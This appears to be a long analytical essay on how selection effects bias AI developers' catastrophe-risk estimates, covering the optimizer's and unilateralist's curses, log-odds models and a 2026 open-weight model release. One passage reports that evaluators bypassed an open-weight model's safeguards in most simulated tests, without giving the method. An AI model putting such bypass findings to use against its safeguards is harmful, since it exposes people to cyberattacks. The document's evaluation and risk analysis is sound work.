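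titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities of extinction follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so a threat ten times as likely to cause extinction is far rarer. The researcher's estimates are wrong by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. About 68 per cent of estimates therefore fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median simulation, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. The threat appeared to have about a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, when the true figure was closer to 1 in a million.

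Experts disagree enormously, so an error this large may not be absurd. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, mentions a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Most of the result comes from selecting the largest of many random errors. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Here a standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. Real differences between the threats reduce this error only slightly, because in this model they are small compared with the errors. With ten threats, the median overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000.

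In the model, speculative threats also tend to be overestimated more than well-studied ones. titotal ran a version with 50 threats of each kind, drawn from the same distribution of true risks but with errors of two orders of magnitude for the speculative threats and one for the well-studied ones. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal suggests that someone could accept both of Ord's figures as unadjusted estimates and still conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat, if they found the AI estimate much more uncertain.

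Replies on the forum focused on the assumptions. The commenter dan.pandori objected that the true risks varied too little and the errors too much, and that this explained the whole result. In response, titotal made the true risks more varied and reduced the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude, but the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100.

Another commenter, Jack_S, raised the serious objection that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start. Under titotal's default settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1 per cent or more is only about 1 in 1,000. A researcher in such a world should distrust almost any estimate of 1 per cent, but the model gives no independent reason to think we live in one. titotal justifies the power law by pointing to earthquakes, wars and other dangers that roughly follow one, but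 acknowledges that each of those power laws covers events of the same kind, whereas the model applies one across different kinds of threat. Jim Buhler similarly questioned whether anyone has a prior that covers causes as different as global health and existential risk.

Jack_S also argued that many people had become worried about AI independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that evidence about AI systems had since strengthened their case. titotal had already addressed part of this argument in the post. Researchers on existential risk know and influence one another, so an early overestimate could have spread among them. Even someone who has only ever estimated the risk from AI may have been asked about it because others had already ranked it first. How much this matters depends on how independent the later judgments were, and the simulation cannot show how independent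 they were. The simulation gives a good reason to expect some upward bias in estimates for top-ranked threats, but its factor of 50,000 does not measure that bias.

Selection could raise campaigners' estimates in another way. titotal suggests that people who think the risk is high may seek each other out and recruit more actively, while those who think it is low may get annoyed and leave. Like a leading developer, campaigners could not fully correct for this by shrinking their own estimates, because the selection is among people.

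The two selection effects can happen at once. Suppose ten people estimate a true risk of 20 per cent, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the person with the lowest estimate founds an AI company and the person with the highest campaigns against it, their estimates will on average be about 5 and 35 per cent, while the mean of all ten will on average be 20 per cent. Selection would therefore produce a wide gap between developers and campaigners even if both groups were honest, and the gap does not show which group is closer to the truth.

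If campaigners' estimates are inflated, they are a poor standard for judging whether developers' estimates are too low. Developers' estimates could be inflated too, since many developers have read the same arguments. Suppose the true risk is 2 per cent, but a shared error has raised the average estimate among developers to 20 per cent. A leader that puts the risk at 8 per cent would be less worried than the average developer but would still overestimate the risk by a factor of four.

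## The unilateralist's curse and the first dangerous deployment

A dangerous AI system need not come from the leading developer. If several developers could each release one, only one of them has to decide that the release is worthwhile, however cautious the others are. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, about geoengineering, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the harms and releases the particles, which cools the planet for all of them.

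"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example of the curse. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

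### How the chance of a harmful initiative grows

The model has *N* agents, each of whom wants what is best for everyone. An initiative has a true value *V*, which is the same whoever carries it out and is negative if the initiative would do more harm than good. Each agent sees only *V* plus an independent error *d*, and acts if the total is above zero.

Suppose the initiative is harmful, so *V* is negative. An agent holds back if its error is no larger than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, one agent holds back with probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* agents hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, because their errors are independent. The initiative goes ahead unless they all hold back, so the chance that it goes ahead is

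1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a standard normal distribution and *V* is −1, then *F*(1) is about 0.84, and a single agent acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The middle column of the table shows what happens as more agents become able to act. The other columns repeat the calculation for initiatives half and twice as harmful.

| Agents able to act | *V* = −0.5 | *V* = −1 | *V* = −2 |
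| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

Very harmful initiatives seldom go ahead in this model, because few agents make a large enough mistake. But if the errors were twice as large, the chance that at least one of five agents would go ahead with an initiative of value −2 would rise from 11 to 58 per cent.

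The agents in the model are unselfish and unbiased, each as likely to underestimate the initiative's value as to overestimate it. But the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and, as in an auction, that estimate tends to exceed the true value by more when the group is larger.

Extra agents do help when an initiative is good. If *V* is +1, a single agent wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, but five agents almost never all hold back. Whether letting many agents act alone is dangerous therefore depends partly on how many of their possible initiatives are harmful.

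The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative. With five such agents, a good initiative with a value of +1 fails 58 per cent of the time, because all five have to judge it worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Giving every AI developer a veto over every release would likewise prevent many good releases as well as many harmful ones.

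### Deploying and leading

To apply the model to AI, suppose that releasing a certain system is worthwhile only if the catastrophe risk is below 10 per cent, a very permissive limit chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The true risk is 20 per cent, and five developers estimate it with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer will release the system only if it underestimates the risk by more than 10 points, or one standard deviation. This is the case where *V* is −1, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five releases the system.

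In the example that opened the argument, the five developers put the risk at 8, 15, 20, 25 and 32 per cent, and only A, at 8 per cent, would release the system. A also invests the most, so the same developer causes both problems. This makes them easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The unilateralist's curse concerns whether anyone deploys a dangerous system, while the selection argument concerns which developer gains the money, staff and computing power to lead.

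Suppose first that C, which correctly puts the risk at 20 per cent, leads because it secured the most chips years ago. A is a small developer several months behind, but its system is already dangerous. A releases the system as a free download. A earns nothing from the release, and C keeps its customers, staff and lead. A dangerous deployment happens even though the leader was right about the risk.

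Now suppose an international authority must license every release. It puts the risk at 20 per cent and refuses all five applications, so nobody deploys. But research is still legal, and A spends $32 billion on it while C spends $20 billion. A builds the most capable system and attracts the staff who want to work on it. The field's leader is then a developer that underestimates the risk by 12 points, although nobody has deployed a dangerous system. A's error could still do harm if the authority came to rely on A's expertise, or if the system was dangerous even inside A's laboratory.

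The same correction can also prevent a harmful release but only partly solve the problem of a leader who underestimates the risk. In the original example, A invests the most and is free to deploy. If A alone raises its estimate to 20 per cent, nobody releases the system, because the lowest estimate is then B's 15 per cent, which is above the limit. But B now invests the most, and B underestimates the risk by five percentage points. The second problem persists because some developer always leads, however high the estimates are, whereas a harmful release requires an estimate below a fixed limit.

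Which problem is worse depends on the kind of harm. If the harm only requires a system good enough to help criminals carry out an attack, a developer behind the frontier can do as much damage as the leader, a few months later. If the strongest systems can contain weaker ones, the leader's judgment matters more. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* relies on the second possibility when it argues that freely downloadable systems, which are about six months behind, would pose only a limited threat of AI takeover if the big companies got their own systems under control.

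The two problems can also compound each other. Bostrom and colleagues mention agents who are unable to act only because they once judged the initiative bad and stopped developing the means. Suppose ten companies consider building the dangerous system, and only the five with the lowest risk estimates do so. Someone who knew only that there were five developers would put the chance of a release at 58 per cent. But those five include the most optimistic of the original ten, so if nobody's estimate has changed, the chance is 82 per cent, the same as with all ten. It would still be 82 per cent if only the most optimistic company were left. Reducing the number of developers therefore does little to lower the chance of a release if the most optimistic ones remain.

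*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a different effect. In its model, if a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, it moves sooner when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, so the most worried players race the hardest. This only happens if the value of acting depends on who acts, and Bostrom and colleagues assume it doesn't.

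### The release of GLM-5.3

Events in 2026 showed how one developer can deploy what a leading developer has held back. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same ability, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

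Within five months the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also had strong abilities of this kind. Anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai first held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It then decided on its own to release them.

Z.ai was behind the leading AI developers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.3's predecessor was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

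The delay also seems to be getting shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A leader that withholds a dangerous system may therefore gain only a few months before someone else can release a similar one.

AISI points out that once a developer makes a model's weights public, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. This assessment is not neutral, because Anthropic, which produced it, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI had also bypassed the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested with little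 difficulty.

It is less clear that the release was harmful on balance, and if it wasn't, it is not an example of the curse. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had become freely available in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert was nervous about the claim and doubted that "fine" was the right word, but still largely stood by it. If Lambert is right, the cautious developers may have been the ones who misjudged *V*.

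A developer can also have public-spirited reasons for releasing its weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, compares open-weight models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Z.ai may also have had commercial reasons, and a company that profits from a release may go ahead even if it estimates the risk correctly. The harm at issue was a rise in cyberattacks, which falls far short of a catastrophe. The episode is good evidence that a developer behind the frontier can deploy what a leader withholds, but we can infer little from it about whether Z.ai made an error.

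The value of a release also depends on what other developers have done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to a similar one. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives attackers an advantage, though Commey adds that other drawbacks of release can still outweigh this. The second release of a dangerous capability therefore usually adds less harm than the first, so most of the harm depends on the most optimistic developer. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar system soon can also sincerely conclude that its own release will make little difference. If several developers reason this way about one another, one of them might release a system that all of them would have preferred to withhold.

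### Whether institutions absorb the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but questions how often it matters in practice. Many cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries usually settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, in which they also share information and compare estimates.

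Other institutions make good use of individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even though many competitors are also searching for drugs, because later trials exist to catch dangerous ones. Most entrepreneurs pursue ideas that other people think are worthless, and society gains from letting them try even though most of those ideas are worthless.

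According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where society has no such protection. One of three clear cases is tail risks, small chances of extreme harm. Because such disasters are rare, institutions have little experience of them and there is little data. People therefore have to rely on models and reach very different conclusions, which means larger errors in the formula above. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments.

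Another is under-regulated areas, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments could not catch pollution. The last is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. Armstrong thought "future—not current" artificial intelligence belonged in all three groups.

Ten years later, that distinction between future and current AI matters much less. Institutions to control releases exist, but they have large gaps. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By then anyone could download the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The US government's ability to delay Anthropic did nothing to stop a Chinese company from releasing its own model.

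Bostrom and colleagues anticipated that if everyone defers to national laws, the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. The curse then moves from companies to countries, though it may be weaker there because fewer countries than companies can build advanced AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of their paper, suggested creating institutions to make such situations less common, especially in matters of global importance.

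Developers of open-weight models have even less to defer to. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the decision to release one rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards. Government testing can come too late to affect the decision. For example, AISI planned to test the open-weight model Kimi K3 only after its weights were public.

Part of Armstrong's response was that small companies need to worry less about the curse than large ones, because governments can more easily regulate their products away afterwards. That argument has aged badly because it does not work for open-weight models, whose copies stay in circulation whatever happens to the company that made them.

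Voluntary restraint has not closed the gap either. In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a single developer stops training and resumes if the others do not follow. The model gives some support to making the pause conditional, because if one of five developers rules out releasing a dangerous system, the chance that someone releases it falls only from 58 to 50 per cent. Most of the benefit would have to come from the other developers' response.

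Still, Armstrong's reservation holds up fairly well for cyberattacks. Anthropic's limited release gave defenders a head start, and after the October disclosures more people and money went into repairing software. Lambert takes a report that cyberattack response teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. But this kind of protection only works against damage that people can repair as it appears, so it would be far less useful against the tail risks that Armstrong set apart.

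### The three curses and the selection of AI leaders

The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse, the unilateralist's curse and the selection of AI leaders all arise because the most favourable of several estimates has the most influence. They differ in how easy the error is to notice and how much one participant can do about it. A bidder who lowers a bid to correct for the curse avoids a loss even if no rival does the same, whereas an AI developer that raises its risk estimate may only let the next most optimistic developer take the lead.

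| Effect | Who makes the error | What reveals it | Who bears the loss | Which correction works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner's curse | The bidder who most overestimates the prize | Winning, and later the prize's actual value | The winner | Shading the bid, by more when there are more bidders |
| Optimizer's curse | A single chooser, about the option that looks best | New data on the chosen option | The chooser, and anyone who relies on the choice | Shrinking each estimate towards a correct prior, or judging the choice on new data |
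| Unilateralist's curse | The agent who most overestimates a harmful initiative | Learning that others could have acted and chose not to | Everyone the initiative affects | Requiring a higher estimate before acting alone, or deciding as a group |
| Selection of AI leaders | The developer that most underestimates catastrophe risk | Rivals' restraint, if it reflects worry about the risk and not a shortage of money or chips | Potentially everyone, including cautious rivals | Raising risk estimates to allow for what leading reveals, if rivals do so too, or pooling all the estimates |

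## How far the leader's estimate falls below the truth

The size of the selection effect depends mainly on how much developers' estimates of catastrophe risk differ and how strongly those estimates affect who leads. A simple model can show how much each factor matters, but its results are only illustrative because nobody knows the true risk and most of the inputs are guesses.

The examples assume a true risk of 10 per cent, a figure that experts at least take seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and a 2 per cent chance if it progressed slowly. A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

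### Errors in log-odds

The earlier examples measured errors in percentage points, which doesn't work well for small risks. With a true risk of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of five estimates would average −1.6 per cent, but a probability can't be negative. Percentage points also make the gap between 1 and 5 per cent look smaller than the gap between 40 and 50 per cent, even though 5 per cent is five times as much risk as 1 per cent.

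*Log-odds* avoid both problems. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 10 per cent risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −2.20 for a 10 per cent risk. A 50 per cent risk has log-odds of 0, and a 1 per cent risk has −4.60. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so an error of any size still leaves an estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

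In the model, developer *i* gives an estimate *q*ᵢ that satisfies

ln[*q*ᵢ/(1 − *q*ᵢ)] = ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] + σ*z*ᵢ

where *r* is the true risk, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and each *z*ᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. If σ is 1 and the true risk is 10 per cent, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 3.9 and 23 per cent.

Developers' estimates in this model are right on average only in log-odds. Half are too high and half too low, but in percentage terms they average about 13 per cent rather than the true 10, because an estimate can be at most 10 points too low but many more points too high.

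### When the lowest estimate always leads

If the developer with the lowest estimate always leads, its estimate falls below the truth by *m*ₙσ on average, where *m*ₙ is the expected largest of *n* standard normal draws, about 1.16 for five developers and 1.54 for ten.

With five developers and a σ of 1, the leader's log-odds average −2.20 − 1.16 = −3.36, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^3.36), or about 3.4 per cent. With ten developers, the log-odds average −3.74, a probability of 2.3 per cent. These are the leader's *typical* estimates, meaning the probabilities that match its average log-odds. The average of its percentage estimates would be slightly higher, at about 4 per cent with five developers.

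This means that with five developers, the leader typically underestimates the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 3.2, whatever the true risk is. For small risks, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so a leader facing a true risk of 1 per cent would put it at about 0.3 per cent. If the true risk were 50 per cent, the leader would put it at 24 per cent.

The result changes a lot with σ:

| σ | Range of about two-thirds of estimates | Leader's typical estimate, five developers | Leader's typical estimate, ten developers |
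| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.3% to 15% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 3.9% to 23% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.5% to 45% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The shape of the error distribution matters much less, at least with few developers. If errors still had a standard deviation of 1 but were equally likely anywhere within a fixed range, as in the oil-tract example, the leader of five would still typically estimate the risk at 3.4 per cent, and the leader of ten at 2.6 per cent instead of 2.3. A distribution with more very large errors would have a bigger effect.

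As for the number of developers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for *m*ₙ that works for anything from two draws to 100 million:

*m*ₙ ≈ [0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942]⁴

According to this formula, the leader's error doubles when the number of developers rises from five to about 60. But *n* should include everyone who could realistically have contended for the lead, not just the companies now at the frontier. That includes people who decided against founding a company because they thought the technology too dangerous. With 100 contenders, the leader's typical estimate would be 0.9 per cent.

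The model also keeps the true risk at 10 per cent as *n* grows, unlike *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where extra labs speed up the race.

These figures can't be used on their own to work out the true risk from the leader's estimate. If the leader puts the risk at 3.4 per cent, the true risk is not necessarily 10 per cent, and the leader might be right. How far to adjust its estimate depends on how likely different levels of risk were to begin with, as in the optimizer's curse.

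### When talent, capital and luck also matter

Optimism about risk is only one of the things that can put a developer in the lead. Suppose each developer has a leadership score that combines everything that helps it get ahead, such as talent, capital, access to chips, luck and willingness to invest, and the developer with the highest score leads. Let ρ be the correlation between a developer's score and its optimism, defined as how far its estimate of the risk falls below the truth. If ρ is 1, optimism alone determines who leads, and if ρ is 0, optimism makes no difference.

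If optimism and the score are both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, a developer's optimism equals ρ times its score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. The leader has the highest of *n* scores, which averages *m*ₙ, and its remainder averages zero, so its expected error is −ρ*m*ₙσ.

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, states the general version of this result and credits it to David and Galambos. In statistics, the leader's optimism is a *concomitant*, a value paired with the one used for selection.

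With a ρ of 0.3, a σ of 1 and five developers, the leader's expected error shrinks from −1.16 to −0.35, and its typical estimate rises from 3.4 to 7.3 per cent. A ρ of 0.3 is a modest assumption, because optimism would have roughly that correlation with the score if it were one of 11 unrelated, equally important influences.

In this case, the leader's error would vary almost as much as that of a developer picked at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.97 according to the formula for the variance of a concomitant. The leader would underestimate the risk about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the lowest estimate always leads. A single leader's estimate would therefore be weak evidence for or against the argument.

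The correlation could also be negative. If the best researchers prefer to work for cautious developers, as Alexander hoped they would, caution could help a developer lead. With a ρ of −0.3, the leader would typically estimate a 10 per cent risk at about 14 per cent. The argument holds only if optimism is an advantage overall, even after accounting for any talent or trust a developer loses because of it.

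### Errors that developers share

So far every developer has made its own independent error, but developers who read the same research will share some of their errors. Let *c* be the correlation between any two developers' errors. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025), a mathematics paper on an unrelated problem, uses the standard way to split such errors into two parts:

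*z*ᵢ = √*c* *S* + √(1 − *c*) *u*ᵢ

Here *S* is the same for every developer and each *u*ᵢ is independent. Since *S* cannot change which estimate is lowest, selection depends only on the *u*ᵢ. When the developer with the lowest estimate always leads, the expected gap between the leader's estimate and the average developer's is *m*ₙσ√(1 − *c*).

With a correlation of 0.5, five developers and a σ of 1, the leader's typical estimate is 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent when errors are independent. Because of the square root, selection has some effect even when errors are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the leader's typical estimate is only 7.1 per cent.

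A shared error creates no disagreement, so the spread of developers' estimates already has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − *c*). Applying the reduction to a σ taken from that spread would count the correlation twice. The selection effect is therefore easier to study than the total error, since we can estimate how far the leader is from the group without knowing how much error developers share.

The shared error is a separate problem. Take the case with a correlation of 0.5, and suppose the shared part is one standard deviation too high or too low:

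| Shared error | Average developer's typical estimate | Leader's typical estimate | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation too high | 18% | 9.0% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4.7% | 10% |
| One standard deviation too low | 5.2% | 2.4% | 10% |

The developers disagree by the same amount in all three rows, and the same developer leads. Selection did not cause the shared error, which cannot be inferred from which developer leads or how far its estimate is from the others. In the first row, the leader is nearly right because its optimism cancels most of the shared pessimism. Raising its estimate to the developers' average would correct for selection but make it less accurate.

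Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the group, such as accidents, tests of AI systems or the judgments of people who relied on different sources. Adding developers who have read the same papers would not reveal the error.

### Several developers at the frontier

If three of ten developers share the frontier, the model needs the average of the three lowest errors. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected value for any rank. For the *r*th highest of *n* standard normal draws, it is

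[*n*! / ((*r* − 1)! (*n* − *r*)!)] ∫ *x* (1 − Φ(*x*))^(*r* − 1) Φ(*x*)^(*n* − *r*) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here *r* is a rank, not the true risk. The integral describes one draw at *x*, *r* − 1 draws above it and *n* − *r* below it. When *r* is 1, the formula becomes the one for *m*ₙ.

When σ is 1, the three lowest of ten estimates fall below the truth by 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 on average. These estimates are typically 2.3, 3.9 and 5.5 per cent. The mean of the three errors is 1.07, which corresponds to an estimate of 3.7 per cent. A frontier made up of the three lowest estimators out of ten is therefore about as biased as a single leader out of five.

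The formula with ρ applies to every rank, so a ρ of 0.3 would reduce the three developers' average error to 0.32 and raise their typical estimate to about 7.5 per cent. If all ten developers shared the frontier equally, there would be no selection effect. But if any frontier developer could cause a catastrophe alone, the estimate of 2.3 per cent matters more than the average.

### Repeated rounds

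Developers compete for the lead again with each new generation of AI systems. Early leaders attract capital, and cautious developers may give up or leave. Whether the bias grows with every round depends on where each round's errors come from.

In the opening example with developers A to E, the average estimate weighted by spending was 16.6 per cent. If a developer's share of the industry's money in each later round is proportional to its previous share times its original spending, the weighted average falls to 14.2 per cent in the second round, 12.6 in the third and 8.6 in the tenth. Extra capital gives A, the most optimistic developer, more influence but does not lower its estimate of 8 per cent, so the average can never fall below that.

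If the two most cautious of five developers leave, the leader's typical estimate is still 3.4 per cent, again assuming a true risk of 10 per cent, a σ of 1 and independent errors. But the typical estimate falls from 10 per cent among all five to about 6 per cent among the remaining three, so the leader looks less unusual. Anyone who compared the leader only with its remaining rivals would underestimate the selection effect.

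The leader's error grows if a newcomer with an independent estimate replaces the most cautious developer in every round. After five replacements, ten developers have taken part and the one with the lowest estimate leads, so the leader's typical estimate is 2.3 per cent. This is the same as if all ten had started together, and the error's growth slows in the same way as more developers join.

The bias compounds when developers inherit the leader's error and then add new errors. Suppose rivals copy the leader's safety arguments and hire its staff, so that all five developers start the second round with its estimate of 3.4 per cent. Each then makes a new independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second leader's typical estimate is 1.9 per cent. If the same thing happens again, the third leader's is 1.1 per cent. By then all five developers share the first leader's error, so their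 modest disagreements would not reveal it.

Selection into the field can have a similar effect before any company exists. AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers. In its data, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI.

AI Impacts treats that gap as a rough upper limit on the bias, because the AGI researchers might have known more. The data are about when AI will arrive, and someone who expects it soon can also think it very dangerous. But if a similar selection effect applied to views about risk, everyone selected would share some of the resulting error.

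A developer's own estimate could also fall if the staff who worry most leave, but this is hard to establish. In September 2026, for example, after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over fears of catastrophe, a senior colleague who was still there put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This case gives little reason to think that those who stay are more optimistic.

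The leader's expected error does not compound if developers judge each generation afresh and the one with the lowest new estimate always leads. The leader may change, but its expected error is the same in every round. The cumulative risk of catastrophe still grows with each generation. If each of five generations carries an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent. A leader that estimates the risk at 3.4 per cent per generation would put that chance at only about 16 per cent.

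Competition can also raise the true risk by making every developer less careful, which is not a selection effect because it doesn't change who leads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race in which all companies invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions.

### Which quantities matter most

For a single leader, the adjustments combine into one expression. Its expected distance from the average developer, in log-odds, is

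ρ × σ√(1 − *c*) × *m*ₙ

where ρ is now the correlation between the leadership score and the part of a developer's optimism that it does not share with the others. If σ is 1, *c* is 0.5, ρ is 0.3 and there are five developers, the leader's typical estimate is 8.0 per cent.

The effect depends most on ρ and the spread of estimates, σ√(1 − *c*), because doubling either one doubles the effect. If nobody knows the correlation between errors, measuring the spread directly is better than guessing σ and *c* separately.

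We have good evidence that experts disagree, but less evidence about how much of their disagreement is random error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. That estimate covers many kinds of question, so it does not give a value of σ for catastrophe risk.

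In the Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios, the median expert puts the risk at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. If two developers accept these figures, but one is sure that progress will be rapid and the other that it will be slow, their estimates will differ by 1.7 in log-odds. Disagreement about the pace of progress alone could therefore produce roughly the spread assumed here.

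Public figures' estimates differ far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If the true risk were 10 per cent and σ were 1, an estimate of 99 per cent would be almost seven standard deviations too high.

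But the same survey found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect what people have read. The opinions of prominent critics and enthusiasts are a poor guide to how much the developers competing for the lead disagree.

Much less is known about ρ. Measuring it would require risk estimates from all the serious contenders, including those that failed or never started. Comparing only the developers now at the frontier could be misleading, because a developer that got there without much optimism probably had an unusual amount of talent or money. The most optimistic of these developers might therefore not be the largest, even if optimism had helped them all get there.

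The number of contenders is also unclear, but it matters less than ρ. If ρ is 0.3, σ is 1 and errors are independent, increasing the number of contenders from five to 100 lowers the leader's typical estimate from 7.3 to 5.0 per cent. Keeping five contenders but raising ρ to 1 lowers it from 7.3 to 3.4 per cent.

With five developers, a true risk of 10 per cent and no shared error, the leader's typical estimate is within one percentage point of the truth if ρ times the spread is below about 0.1. This would be true if the spread were 1 and ρ were less than 0.1, perhaps because access to chips almost entirely determined who led, or if ρ were 0.3 and the spread were less than a third. The leader's typical estimate would be less than half the true risk only if the product exceeded about 0.64. With a spread of 1, this would require optimism to be one of the main reasons that developers lead.

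## Underestimating risk, tolerating it, or racing despite it

The boldest developer may underestimate the risk. It may also judge the risk correctly but mind it less, expect other people to bear most of the loss, or believe that a rival would build the same system less safely. These developers look much alike from the outside, but not all of them are making a mistake.

### Four reasons in one rule

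Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a system now or hold it back, and only the first release of such a system matters. The developer estimates that its release would lead to catastrophe with probability *q*. It also estimates that if it holds back, a rival will release instead with probability *h*, and that the rival's release would lead to catastrophe with probability *q*′. By these estimates, releasing the system adds *q* − *hq*′ to the risk.

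Let *T* be the developer's risk tolerance, measured as the largest added risk it would accept for the gain from releasing if it bore the whole loss. If it bears only a share *s* of the loss, and minds losses in proportion to their size, it will accept an added risk of *T*/*s*. It therefore releases the system when

*q* − *hq*′ < *T*/*s*

In the table below, the true risk is 20 per cent. One developer is cautious, and each of the others differs from it in one respect. The developer that distrusts its rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will release a system with a 24 per cent risk, so its *hq*′ is 12 per cent.

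| Developer | *q* | *hq*′ | *T* | *s* | Added risk | Limit (*T*/*s*) | Releases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 20% | 0 | 10% | 100% | 20% | 10% | No |
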